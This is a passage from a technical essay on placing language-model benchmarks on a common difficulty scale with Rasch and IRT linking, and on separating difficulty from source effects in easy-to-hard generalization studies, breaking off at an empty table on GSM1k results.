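The zero point of a Rasch scale is arbitrary, because adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. Two tests fitted separately therefore have unrelated zero points. Putting them on one scale requires what *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) calls anchors, typically questions or test-takers that the tests share.

For example, suppose two language models take tests A and B. Their estimated abilities are 3.0 and 2.0 on A's scale, and 0.5 and −0.5 on B's. If each model's true ability is the same on both tests, values on B's scale are 2.5 lower than their equivalents on A's, so a question with difficulty 0 on B's scale has difficulty 2.5 on A's. If the tests share questions, the difficulties of those questions can be compared in the same way to find the offset. The roughly 781 problems that HARP seems to share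 with MATH could link those two datasets.

Language models are convenient anchors because one model can answer every question in many benchmarks, which few people would do. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* uses models this way to calibrate large benchmarks in parts, fitting each part separately and then shifting the parts' scales until the same models' results agree across parts.

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* fitted difficulty separately for each dataset and did not link the resulting scales. Its hardest GSM8K bin and its hardest MATH bin are therefore not comparable, because each contains the hardest tenth of its own dataset. Treating the bin numbers as one scale would mean rating some grade-school word problems as hard as the hardest contest problems.

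The data might allow GSM8K and the level 5 problems in MATH to be linked, since 5,870 models had answered the first and 4,437 the second. Only models that answered both could serve as anchors, and many of these would contribute little. In the Rasch model, the information an answer gives about a model's ability is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of success. A question that a model has a 99% chance of solving is only about 4% as informative as one it has a 50% chance of solving. Strong models that solve nearly all of GSM8K and weak models that solve almost none of level 5 would therefore be poor anchors.

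### A common scale for whole benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, linked 38 benchmarks through 179 language models. The benchmarks include GSM8K, level 5 of MATH, a mock version of the AIME and FrontierMath. Their formula resembles the Rasch model but predicts a model's score on a whole benchmark:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(C - D)}}$$

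$C$ is the model's capability and $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope $\alpha$ reflects how much the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. To fix the scale, Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations of model and benchmark. This was enough to link the benchmarks because they kept only models with results on at least four of them. The difficulty estimates for the newest and hardest benchmarks are less certain because most models score close to zero on them, and Ho and colleagues think the fit probably overestimates their difficulty.

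A scale built from average scores can show how far apart two benchmarks are in overall difficulty, but not which GSM8K questions are as hard as which MATH questions. Matching questions by difficulty requires results for individual questions. Ho and colleagues used averages because those are the only published results for many benchmarks, and they suggest a question-level version as future work.

Their results also show that a single ability isn't always enough to predict a model's scores. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A link between those two benchmarks would therefore depend on whether it was estimated from Claude or Gemini models. The problem is probably smaller for GSM8K and MATH, which are closer in subject,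 but models could still differ in how strong they are at geometry relative to arithmetic.

### Easy2Hard-Bench

*Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024) rates the difficulty of individual questions in six datasets. The ratings are based on people's results for three of the datasets and on the results of language models on a public leaderboard for the other three.

| Dataset | Questions | Results from | Rating method |
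|---|---|---|---|
| AMC, AIME and HMMT mathematics contests | 3,975 | Students | IRT |
| Codeforces programming problems | 7,663 | Contestants | Glicko-2 |
| Lichess chess puzzles | 76,763 | Players | Glicko-2 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | Language models | IRT |
| ARC | 1,172 | Language models | IRT |
| WinoGrande | 1,267 | Language models | IRT |

Glicko-2 is a rating system for players of games such as chess. Ding and colleagues treat each attempt at a problem as a game between the contestant and the problem, so a problem's rating rises when a strong contestant fails to solve it. Glicko-2 also allows for changes in a contestant's ability over time, which the Rasch model doesn't.

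All six datasets have ratings from 0 to 1, but Ding and colleagues normalised each dataset separately, so the ratings are not on the same scale. A GSM8K problem about a boy giving away stickers is rated 0.76, nearly the same as a combinatorics problem from HMMT, the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, which is rated 0.78. An AMC problem about two people frosting cupcakes, which would fit easily into GSM8K, is rated only 0.13.

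#### Joining AMC, AIME and HMMT

Only the mathematics contests combine several sources, including the AMC 8, 10 and 12, the AIME, and the November and February rounds of HMMT. Ding and colleagues had the percentage of students who solved each AMC and AIME problem, but these percentages come from different groups of students. If the average ability is 0 among AMC students and 2.5 among AIME students, a problem that about half of the students solve has a difficulty near 0 on the AMC and near 2.5 on the AIME.

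Ding and colleagues used AoPS ratings of the contests to put them on one scale, and assumed that the students at each contest level are equally able every year. The distance between AMC and AIME problems on this scale therefore depends on the AoPS community's judgement, not on shared questions or test-takers. They cite the scale's agreement with AoPS as support for its accuracy, but a scale built on those ratings would probably agree with them even if it were inaccurate.

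A stronger link may be possible because students qualify for the AIME through the AMC. Individual results for students who took both exams could put the problems on one scale without contest ratings, but the percentages for each problem don't show which students solved which problems.

The published difficulties are also for slightly different questions from the ones in the benchmark. Ding and colleagues removed the five answer choices from AMC questions, which gives language models the same answer format in every contest, but the difficulty ratings come from students who saw the choices. A guessing parameter can correct for lucky guesses, but not for the other help that choices give. Some HMMT problems come from team rounds, where the result shows whether a group could solve the problem, not whether a single student could.

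#### Training on different difficulties

Ding and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on the mathematics contests and on GSM8K, using one of seven difficulty ranges at a time. For the contests, they held out 1,000 problems for testing and trained on the rest, about 425 per range. They compared each model with one trained on the same number of problems of random difficulty.

The advantage over training on random problems was largest when the training and test problems had similar difficulty. Models trained on harder problems generalized much worse than the model trained on random ones. In a third experiment, a small GPT-2 model trained on chess games and then on Lichess puzzles generalized across a wider range of difficulty.

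In the contest data, the good results when training and test difficulty matched could partly reflect a shared source. Easy problems come mostly from the AMC and the hardest ones mostly from HMMT, so problems of similar difficulty are more likely to come from the same contest. But GSM8K, which has only one source, showed a similar pattern, as did several datasets in the ten-bin experiment, so source is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The comparisons with random-difficulty training are also noisy, because each dataset had only one random-difficulty model, and a lucky or unlucky result for that model would affect all seven comparisons.

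### People and models find different questions hard

It matters whose answers determine the scale because people and language models can find different questions hard. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* compared its IRT ratings with human measures of difficulty such as school grade, expert ratings and the length of the answer. Most of the rank correlations, which range from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones, were close to zero. The table shows the highest values and some exceptions to them.

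| Dataset | Measure | Correlation with IRT difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, level 5 | Length of answer | 0.56 |
| GSM8K | Number of solution steps | 0.49 |
| BBH | Length of question | 0.42 |
| MATH, level 5 | Number of solution steps | −0.08 |
| MMLU-Pro | Length of answer | −0.28 |

The value of 0.56 is uncertain because a caption in the same paper describes the correlations with answer length as consistently negative. Even a correlation of 0.49 is modest. Assuming roughly normal distributions, splitting both GSM8K rankings at the median would put about two thirds of the questions in the same half of both rankings, compared with 50% by chance.

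Individual questions can be much harder or easier for language models than their grade level suggests. One third-grade question in ARC asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction of its motion. It is in the hardest bin for language models, and both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B got it wrong. An eighth-grade question about the harmful effects of dams is in the easiest bin.

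These correlations probably understate how well human difficulty ratings predict what models find hard over a wider range. The ARC data leaves out the Easy set. The MATH data contains only level 5 problems, so it can't show whether levels 1 to 5 match model difficulty. The levels clearly do to some extent, since the models Yadav and colleagues trained did far better on level 1 algebra than on level 5. Human ratings may therefore be adequate for separating school arithmetic from olympiad problems but poor for ranking questions within either group.

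Answer length and school grade are also only indirect measures of what people find hard. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Park and colleagues used a more direct measure. They had 65 language models answer test questions and fitted a Rasch model to the answers. The resulting difficulties correlated at only 0.35 with those from an ordinary IRT calibration of the questions.

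Agreement was higher in Easy2Hard-Bench. When 50 students judged which of two questions was harder, the majority agreed with the model-based ratings for 94% of GSM8K pairs, 74% of ARC pairs and 73% of WinoGrande pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. But Ding and colleagues left out pairs with similar ratings, which are the hardest to judge. They had also chosen language models whose results matched human rankings as closely as possible, which accounts for some of the agreement.

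Language models' difficulty ratings are not a good substitute for either kind of data. Wang and colleagues gave several models 1,443 reading and writing questions from a college admission test, each labelled easy, medium or hard. GPT-4.1 did best, with a weighted kappa of 0.578, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. All the models had trouble identifying hard questions, and the newer GPT-5.4 tended to rate questions as too easy.

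### How a model-based scale can hide the source effect

Difficulty estimated from models' errors reflects everything that makes models fail. If a source has an unfamiliar style that lowers every model's accuracy, its questions get higher difficulty ratings. Matching questions on those ratings then removes the effect the comparison was supposed to measure.

Suppose sources A and B each have three questions, and the content is equally demanding in both. B's unfamiliar format makes each of its questions one unit harder for every language model. The table shows the results for a model with ability 1.

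| Difficulty of content | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | Model-based difficulty in A | Model-based difficulty in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 50% | 27% | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 27% | 12% | 2 | 3 |

On questions with equal content, the model averages 50% on source A and 30% on source B, so the source effect is 20 points. On questions with equal model-based difficulty, it solves 50% from each source at difficulty 1 and 27% from each at difficulty 2. Matching on this difficulty makes the source effect zero by construction, even though B's format lowers every model's score.

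Linking two tests through the models that took both assumes that each model is equally able on both, so anything that lowers all models' scores on one test counts as difficulty. Data from more models doesn't help if they all have the same weakness. When *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* refitted its ratings with a random quarter of the models, the new rankings had correlations of at least 0.998 with the original ones. This shows that the ratings contain little random noise, but it doesn't rule out distortion from weaknesses that all the models share.

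A common difficulty scale only partly removes a source effect that varies between models. Suppose every model has ability 1, and B's format adds two units of difficulty for half of them and none for the other half, who are familiar with it. On a B question with content difficulty 0, the familiar models succeed 73% of the time and the others 27%. The average is 50%, so the question gets a difficulty of 1. All the models solve an A question of difficulty 1 half the time, so the familiar models seem to gain 23 points from the change of source and the others seem to lose 23. Compared with an A question of the same content difficulty, the familiar models actually lose nothing and the others lose 46 points. The scale preserves the 46-point difference between the groups but not the size of each group's loss.

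A published test for benchmark gaming may have missed an effect because it estimated each benchmark's difficulty along with each model's capability. Ho and colleagues estimated models' capability once from benchmarks on which AI companies report results and once from other benchmarks. The estimates from the reported benchmarks were only 0.12 units higher, which was not statistically significant. For comparison, GPT-4 and GPT-5 differ by about 1.05 units. But if companies' training had helped all models equally on the reported benchmarks, those benchmarks would mostly have looked easier, and the models' estimated capability would have changed little.

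Difficulty based on people's answers avoids the problem, because a format that is hard only for language models doesn't affect those answers. But it can miss things that are hard only for models. For example, MATH describes its diagrams in drawing code, while a student sees the finished picture. Any resulting loss in model accuracy would count as a source effect, which seems right for a difference in format. It is less clear whether long calculations should count the same way. If they are easy for people with calculators but hard for models, a source with many of them would also seem to have a large source effect. In Easy2Hard-Bench, Claude 3 Opus even did better on some of the chess puzzles that people found harder.

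People can be unfamiliar with a source too. Students who have practised for the AMC may find an HMMT problem hard partly because of its style, and that part would count as difficulty on a human scale. Still, a human-based scale is the better choice for measuring a source effect common to all language models, since a model-based one can't detect it. Comparing results on both scales would also help identify the cause. If the source effect is large on the human scale and small on the model scale, it comes mainly from something that affects most models alike, perhaps an unfamiliar format or a kind of difficulty that people don't notice.

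### Vertical scaling and construct shift

Schools faced a similar problem with their tests long before language models. Vertical scaling puts tests for different grades on one scale so that schools can measure how much pupils learn from year to year. Third-graders and eighth-graders can't usefully take the same test, so each grade's test shares some questions with the next grade's, from grade 3 up to grade 8.

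Errors accumulate along such a chain. If each of the five links between grades 3 and 8 has an independent standard error of 0.1 units, the distance between the two grades has a standard error of about 0.22. A chain from GSM8K through MATH and the AIME to FrontierMath would accumulate error in the same way, and it would need shared questions or suitable models at every step.

A deeper problem is that the subject changes from grade to grade, which specialists call construct shift. Third-grade mathematics is mostly arithmetic, while eighth-grade mathematics includes much more algebra and geometry. Putting both on a single scale assumes they are easier and harder versions of one skill. If they are different skills, the measured difference in difficulty between the tests depends on who takes them.

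For example, suppose one language model has an ability of 2 in arithmetic and 0 in geometry, and another has an ability of 1 in both. An arithmetic test and a geometry test each contain questions of difficulty 0 on their own subject's scale. Linking the tests through the first model makes the geometry questions 2 units harder than the arithmetic ones, while linking them through the second makes the two sets equally hard. Neither result is wrong, but no single number describes the difference for both models.

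Anyone who links GSM8K to MATH could test the link by calculating it separately for several model families, and for general models and models with extra mathematics training. If the links differ by much more than their standard errors, the two datasets measure partly different skills, and a difficulty-matched comparison would depend on which models are used as anchors. Similar links would not rule out a source effect, because an effect common to all the models would not make the links differ.

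### Questions that are harder for one group

Differential item functioning means that a question is harder for one group than for another of equal ability. A mathematics question about baseball innings may be harder for pupils who have never seen the game. Researchers detect this by comparing pupils from both groups who have similar total scores. If one group still does worse on a particular question, something other than general ability is probably affecting their answers.

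The same method can measure part of a source effect by comparing language models trained on a source's style with models that weren't. Suppose both groups solve 70% of the questions in A, but on B, the models trained on B's style solve 60% and the others 45%. Both groups answered the same B questions, so the questions' difficulty can't explain the 15-point difference. Unfamiliarity with the style is one possible cause, but training on B's style may also have taught the first group some of B's subject matter. A clean test needs training material that differs in style but not in topic.

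The matching should use only scores on A, provided both groups are equally familiar with it. If the total scores included B, the unfamiliar models' losses on B would make them look less able overall, and matching on those totals would hide part of the effect. School researchers can usually assume that most questions on a test are fair to both groups, but a change of source may affect every question in B. Translated benchmarks have a similar problem, since a change of language can lower performance on the whole test. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) examines IRT in that setting.

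Researchers can also look for such patterns without choosing the groups in advance. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) gives each model and question a position in an abstract space, in addition to the usual ability and difficulty. A model is more likely to solve nearby questions than its ability alone would predict. If B's questions lay close together and near the models trained on similar material, that would be evidence of a source effect. A drop in accuracy shared by all models would still raise the questions' estimated difficulty instead of changing their positions. Measuring that drop requires human data or an experiment that changes the source but not the content.

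## Training on one source and testing on a harder one

Most of the experiments that found little transfer loss used a single dataset. In one experiment that used two, Hase and colleagues always tested on MMLU's college questions and made the prompt examples easier in steps, down to third-grade questions from ARC. Other researchers have used different sources for the easy and hard data in experiments on mathematics problems, models that judge answers, and agents that act in simulated environments. Something else nearly always changes along with the source, which limits what each experiment can show about domain shift.

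### School examples for college questions

Llama-2-70b saw ten solved examples before each college question. The table gives the SGR for each kind of example, and the third column converts the SGR into accuracy. The conversion assumes that college examples add 8.5 points, which is the gain from ten random examples on the high-school and college questions combined.

| Examples from | SGR | Approximate gain in points | Changes from the row above |
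|---|---|---|---|
| College MMLU | 100% by definition | 8.5 | – |
| High-school MMLU | 97% | 8.2 | Level, exams, some topics |
| Grade 8 ARC | 74% | 6.3 | Level, source, subjects |
| Grade 3 ARC | 57% | 4.8 | Grade, some topics |

The last step is the easiest to interpret because the grade 8 and grade 3 examples both come from ARC. The main changes are the grade and the school topics that go with it. SGR falls by 17 percentage points, or about 1.4 points of accuracy, which is roughly nine of the 603 college questions.

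Grade 8 ARC questions are at a lower level than high-school MMLU questions, come from different exams, and don't cover mathematics or computer science. Those two subjects make up 222 of the 603 college questions (37%) and about 36% of the high-school questions. Ten random high-school examples would therefore include three or four on these subjects on average, while ten ARC examples would include none because ARC covers only science. The format stays the same because Hase and colleagues used one prompt template for both datasets and scored the answer choices in the same way.

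Accuracy by subject would help explain this step. If the ARC examples led to lower accuracy than the high-school ones mainly in mathematics and computer science, the likely cause would be that ARC lacks those subjects. If the loss were just as large in biology, the level or style of the questions would be a more plausible cause. MMLU also has an elementary mathematics test, so researchers could lower the level of the mathematics examples without switching to another benchmark.

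A rough calculation can divide the 23 points of SGR lost in this step between grade level and the change in source and subject. SGR falls by 3.4 points per grade from grade 8 to grade 3. High-school questions are one to four grades above grade 8, so at the same rate the lower level would account for 3 to 14 points, leaving 9 to 20 for source and subject. But the rate may not be constant. Within MMLU, moving from college to high-school examples lowers SGR by only 3 points, which suggests that the level matters less near the top. If so, source and subject would account for more of the 23 points.

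All of this depends on very imprecise estimates. The 97% estimate for high-school examples has a confidence interval from 38% to 156%, which includes both ARC values. Hase and colleagues give no intervals for the ARC values. The differences between the three estimates are probably more precise than the estimates themselves, because all three use the same college questions, untrained score and score for college examples. An error in the untrained score, for instance, would move all three in the same direction.

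Even so, the differences are small. If two prompts led to different results on 15% of the college questions, one right and the other wrong, the difference in accuracy would have a standard error of about 1.6 points. Hase and colleagues averaged over five random sets of examples, which reduces the error from the choice of examples but not the error from having only 603 questions. The losses of 2.0 points from high school to grade 8 and 1.4 points from grade 8 to grade 3 could therefore both be due to chance. The combined loss of 3.4 points is more likely to be real, but it mixes the effects of level, source and subject.

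#### Other ways of training

Hase and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with linear probes and fine-tuning, using 160 examples each time. *The unreasonable effectiveness of easy training data* reports that high-school examples did as well as college ones with all three methods. Third-grade examples did worse, and with probes and fine-tuning they left the model less accurate on the college questions than it was with no training, so SGR was negative.

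The contrast with prompting may be smaller than it looks. On the high-school and college questions combined, 160 random examples added only 4.7 points with probes and 4.5 with fine-tuning. In prompts, third-grade examples gave about 3.7 points less than college ones. The same loss with probes or fine-tuning would give an SGR of about 20%, and losing one more point would make it negative. The small denominator can therefore explain much of the difference between 57% and a negative value.

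How good the result sounds also depends on the measure. In his summary, Hase describes college scores after third-grade training as almost as good as those after college training. A loss of 3.7 points fits that description, but third-grade training also provides less than 60% of the benefit of training on college examples.

#### How much of the benefit is format

Third-grade examples share MMLU's layout, so some of their benefit may come from format alone. Hase and colleagues tested trivially simple prompts on MMLU and StrategyQA with two models. ChatGPT wrote the prompt questions, such as which of four household objects people use to wash dishes.

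Accuracy on hard questions still varied with the kind of examples in the prompt. In three of the four combinations of model and dataset, the best prompt was significantly better than the others. All the prompts had the same format, so something other than format must have mattered too, but it is hard to say what. ChatGPT's questions are easier than real exam questions, but they also come from another source and contain no exam material. A difference in accuracy between prompts with ChatGPT's questions and prompts with real ones could therefore come from difficulty, source or subject.

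### Reinforcement learning on grade-school mathematics

In the mathematics experiment by Yadav and colleagues, models scored higher on MATH after training on GSM8K, the easier source, than after training on MATH itself. The lead was 2.9 points at 3 billion parameters and about 5 points at 1.5 billion. If the test again had 1,892 problems, the larger lead is about three standard errors, so the choice of test problems is unlikely to explain it.

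Using GSM8K instead of MATH for training changes the source, the subjects and the difficulty. The answer format hardly changes, because the test leaves out answers such as polynomials and matrices. One might expect each of the three changes to hurt. Let $d$ be the harm from easier problems, $s$ the harm from a different source and different subjects, and $b$ the combined effect of everything that favoured the GSM8K copy. Then, for the smaller model,

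$$\text{transfer loss} = d + s - b \approx -5$$

If neither $d$ nor $s$ is negative, $b$ is at least 5 points. The result doesn't otherwise limit $d$ and $s$, which could total 1 point with $b$ at 6, or 10 points with $b$ at 15. A lead for the easier source therefore rules out a large net loss on this test, but it doesn't show that the change of source was harmless.

The different training recipes could be part of $b$. Another part could come from the training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In GRPO, a model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing about which to prefer. With $k$ attempts and a chance of success $p$, the probability of a mixed result is

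$$1 - p^k - (1-p)^k$$

If a model attempts a problem eight times, the chance of getting both correct and incorrect answers is 99% when it solves the problem half the time, 34% when it solves it 5% of the time and 8% when it solves it 1% of the time. A small model may therefore get more useful training from a thousand GSM8K problems than from a thousand contest problems, most of which it never solves.

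This would be an effect of difficulty, not of how well skills carry over from easy problems to hard ones. It also fits another result from Yadav and colleagues, in which training on only the lower-difficulty problems matched the accuracy of training on the full dataset in about 45% of the training steps. The GSM8K copy's lead was also larger in the smaller model, for which more of MATH would be too hard, although the 2-point difference between the two leads could easily be chance.

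Reinforcement learning also removes the difference in solution style from the source shift, because the model learns from its own attempts instead of imitating the detailed explanations in GSM8K or the terse solutions in MATH. Only the problems and final answers come from the dataset. The effect of source may be larger when a model trains on written solutions, as in the ten-bin experiment, where fine-tuning on MATH's own solutions made every model worse.

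### Finding errors in solutions

How hard a solution is to judge depends on who or what wrote it as well as on the problem. ProcessBench, a benchmark from 2024, tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a step-by-step solution, or recognize that there isn't one. The problems come from GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, and language models wrote the solutions. Open reward models typically do worse on the two olympiad sets than on GSM8K and MATH.

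The task format is the same across the sets, but source, subject and difficulty all change. Familiarity changes too, because many of these reward models were trained on solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems. Those two sets are therefore both easier and closer to the training data, so a drop on the olympiad sets could reflect either greater difficulty or less familiar problems.

A change of source is unlikely to be the whole explanation. ProcessBench also reports results for a reward model fine-tuned on PRM800K, whose problems all come from MATH. That model did better on the olympiad sets than the open reward models did, even though those problems also came from outside its training source. PRM800K includes human judgements of individual steps, while some of the other models learned from automatic labels, so label quality probably matters.

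Longer solutions can also lower scores. Suppose a reward model has a 95% chance of judging each step of a correct solution correctly, independently of the other steps. It will accept a correct five-step solution 77% of the time, but a correct fifteen-step solution only 46%. If olympiad problems have longer solutions, scores on them would be lower even if each step were no harder to judge.

The models that wrote the solutions also matter, because they make different mistakes on different problems. A wrong solution to a grade-school problem may contain an arithmetic slip, while a wrong solution to an olympiad problem may look convincing except for one subtle error. Using the same models for every source doesn't remove this difference. A closer comparison would use one model's solutions, all of equal length, to level 5 MATH problems and the easier OlympiadBench problems. If a reward model trained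 on MATH still did much worse on OlympiadBench, the source would be a more likely cause.

### Reward models on unrelated tasks

Reward models can also transfer between tasks that share almost no content. *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) introduces 69 pairs of training and test datasets in eight categories. For each pair, a reward model learns to choose the better of two responses on one dataset and is then tested on the other, where guessing would score 50%.

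Clymer and colleagues trained LLaMA-30B on easy Raven matrices, puzzles in which one has to complete a pattern, and tested it on much harder ones in the same format. It chose the better response 75% of the time. Another pair of training and test sets differs in source and subject. After training on Python programming instructions, LLaMA-30B chose correctly on 84% of US history questions. Both tasks require choosing between two responses, and it is unclear which is harder.

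The raw scores suggest that harder puzzles did more damage than a completely different subject. But they don't show how well the model would have done on each test with no training, or with training on that test's own data. Clymer and colleagues define two measures that take this into account:

$$\text{elicitation} = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad \text{differential elicitation} = \frac{S-Z}{T}$$

$S$ is the accuracy on the test dataset after training on the other one. $T$ is the best accuracy they reached by tuning on up to 650 examples of the test task, cleaned of misleading cues where necessary. $Z$ is the accuracy of a rule that needs no training, which always picks the response that the base model considers more probable. With $T$ as the hard-trained score and $Z$ as the untrained one, SGR is $(S-Z)/(T-Z)$, which one can calculate from the other two measures:

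$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{differential elicitation}}{1 - \text{elicitation} + \text{differential elicitation}}$$

The table combines the two real values of $S$ with invented values of $Z$ and $T$.

| | Easy → hard puzzles | Python → US history |
|---|---|---|
| $Z$, no training (invented) | 50% | 80% |
| $S$, trained on the other dataset | 75% | 84% |
| $T$, tuned on the test task (invented) | 90% | 90% |
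| Elicitation | 83% | 93% |
| Differential elicitation | 28% | 4% |
| SGR | 63% | 40% |

With these values, elicitation is higher for the change of subject, while differential elicitation and SGR are higher for the change of difficulty. The conclusion depends on how well the base model could judge history answers before it trained on Python.

Clymer and colleagues found that their reward models generally scored the more probable response higher, which explains part of the models' success on tasks very different from their training data. ChatGPT wrote many of the worse responses, with instructions to make them hard to recognise as bad. If the base model assigns lower probability to such responses in both history and programming, a reward model trained on programming can do well on history without having learned anything that applies to history.

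$T$ is also imperfect, because tuning on the test task may teach a model a new skill instead of bringing out one it already had. Clymer and colleagues found evidence of this in some simple algorithmic tasks. If the same happens with Raven matrices, $T$ overstates what the model could already do, and the loss on harder puzzles looks too large.

The size of a domain shift is also a poor guide to the harm it does. Some of the hardest pairs involve small changes, such as a prompt that offers the model $100 for a wrong answer. Models that had learned to judge ordinary responses often failed on these, perhaps because they had learned to recognise text that resembles what people write on the internet. A change of subject may do little harm if a model's usual cues still work. Clymer and colleagues put the 15 most challenging pairs into a benchmark. On six of them, even the methods that did better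 than standard fine-tuning scored close to or below chance.

### Agents inside and outside their training environment

The contrast between difficulty and domain is much larger for agents. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in five environments. These were WebShop (online shopping), SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting items in Minecraft), ALFWorld (household tasks) and BabyAI (tasks on a grid).

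Xi and colleagues divided the tasks in each environment into easy and hard ones, based on how often the untrained 7B model succeeded in eight attempts, then trained on one half and tested on both. In WebShop, the 7B model scored 17.4% on the hard tasks before training, 77.5% after training on easy tasks, and 81.4% after training on hard ones. The gains are 60.1 and 64.0 points, so SGR is 94%. The other values in the table follow from their results in the same way.

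| Environment | Transfer loss, 3B | SGR, 3B | Transfer loss, 7B | SGR, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 9.2 | 88% | 3.9 | 94% |
| SearchQA | 2.5 | 81% | 5.9 | 64% |
| TextCraft | −7.2 | 118% | 9.9 | 76% |
| ALFWorld | 10.9 | 87% | 4.9 | 93% |
| BabyAI | −1.7 | 106% | 1.8 | 94% |

Across all five environments, training on easy tasks produced 94% of the total gain from training on hard tasks for the 3B model and 88% for the 7B model. The easy and hard halves share the same source and format, though they may still contain different kinds of task. A single result can be noisy. In TextCraft, training on easy tasks was 7.2 points better than training on hard tasks for one model and 9.9 points worse for the other.

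On SearchQA, the 7B model trained on easy questions scored 85.8% on easy questions and 21.1% on hard ones, a gap of 64.7 points. Training on hard questions raised the hard score only to 27.0%, so transfer loss accounts for 5.9 points of the gap, or 9%. Most of the rest comes from the change of difficulty within one environment. Some of that may not be difficulty in the usual sense. Xi and colleagues accepted only exact matches with the reference answer, so questions with oddly worded reference answers would probably also end up in the hard half.

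#### Transfer to a new environment

In a second experiment, Xi and colleagues trained on all the tasks in one environment and tested in the other four. The table shows the gains over the untrained model in percentage points.

| Training environment | Gain there, 3B | Average gain elsewhere, 3B | Gain there, 7B | Average gain elsewhere, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 72.6 | 6.3 | 57.9 | 4.8 |
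| SearchQA | 18.1 | 4.7 | 14.9 | 5.9 |
| TextCraft | 59.4 | −0.7 | 47.3 | 6.7 |
| ALFWorld | 78.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 3.1 |
| BabyAI | 24.7 | 1.4 | 21.8 | −3.2 |

Training in one environment raised scores in a new one by an average of 3.3 points for the 3B model and 3.4 points for the 7B model. Scores in the training environment rose by an average of 50.7 and 41.5 points, so training elsewhere gave only about 7% and 8% of the gain from training in the same environment. When the environment stayed the same, training on easy tasks gave 94% and 88% of the gain from training on hard ones.

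The contrast is too large to be noise, but it is weak evidence of how much GSM8K and MATH differ. A new environment changes the subject, the knowledge an agent needs, what it observes and which actions it can take. An agent trained to shop online has never practised the commands for moving around a house. Two mathematics datasets differ much less, because in both a model reads a problem and writes an answer.

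Difficulty also varies between environments. For the 7B model, more than 60% of the total gain in new environments came from BabyAI, where the untrained model already succeeded 67% of the time. In ALFWorld and SearchQA, where it had succeeded about 27% and 31% of the time, training in other environments slightly lowered its average score. Easier environments may be easier to transfer to, but BabyAI also lists the available actions at every step, while ALFWorld returns the same uninformative message for any invalid action. Xi and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to ALFWorld and SearchQA to strict action rules and sparse feedback, which are differences in format rather than difficulty.

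Format may also explain the largest loss. After training in BabyAI, the 7B model's score in WebShop fell from 28.6% to 10.3%. Xi and colleagues suggest that the model came to depend on BabyAI's lists of actions, which WebShop doesn't provide. However, the 3B model trained on the same lists, and its WebShop score rose from 15.3% to 28.4%. Training in BabyAI therefore doesn't always make a model depend on the lists. Each model was trained only once, so the loss may be specific to the 7B model's run.

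Training transferred better between similar environments. Training in SearchQA raised WebShop scores by 7.7 points for the 3B model and 18.5 points for the 7B model, probably because both environments reward precise search queries. In an example from Xi and colleagues, the untrained agent pasted the whole instruction into the shop's search bar, while the agent trained in SearchQA searched for the key details and found the right product.

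Xi and colleagues also used GPT-5-mini to sort the agents' failures by type. In WebShop, losing track of earlier information accounted for 4.3% of failures among agents trained there and 21.9% among agents trained elsewhere, so the change of environment seems to have caused this kind of error. In SearchQA, guessing or making up an answer accounted for 23.8% of failures among agents trained there and 21.2% among the others. Those proportions are similar, so these errors probably come from the questions themselves or from a weakness that all the agents share.

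## Experiments that change only the source or only the difficulty

Moving from GSM8K to MATH changes many things at once. Researchers have more control when they write the questions themselves. They can have new writers imitate an existing test at the same difficulty, or they can make one type of problem harder. If each new question is a version of an old one, the topics also stay the same.

The control is never complete. Rewording a question can make it harder to understand, and a harder question is usually also longer.

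### A second GSM8K by other writers

GSM1k is a set of 1,205 new word problems modelled on GSM8K. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, paid American annotators to write it without help from language models (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*). The project cost about $180,000.

Zhang and colleagues matched difficulty mainly by the number of steps in the solution. An annotator saw three GSM8K problems with the same number of steps and wrote a new one with that number. Other annotators then solved each problem without seeing its answer, and the researchers dropped every problem with conflicting answers, which left 1,419 of 2,108. A quality audit removed a few more. Finally, because models do worse with large numbers, the researchers discarded problems until the answers were about as large as GSM8K's.

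They also checked the match in several ways:

- Annotators looked for the one GSM1k problem among four from GSM8K. They found it 21.8% of the time, and guessing would succeed 20% of the time.
- In 15 minutes, 14 annotators solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems.
- GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8K, scored about the same on both sets.

The solving test is imprecise. If the reported spreads are standard deviations across annotators, the difference of 0.29 problems has a standard error of about 0.4, so GSM1k could be somewhat harder or noticeably easier. The two old models are also a weak check, because they probably solve too few problems of either kind to show a difference. If anything, GSM1k is probably slightly easier, because dropping a third of the problems over conflicting answers would tend to remove the confusing ones.

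The table shows the five largest drops.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
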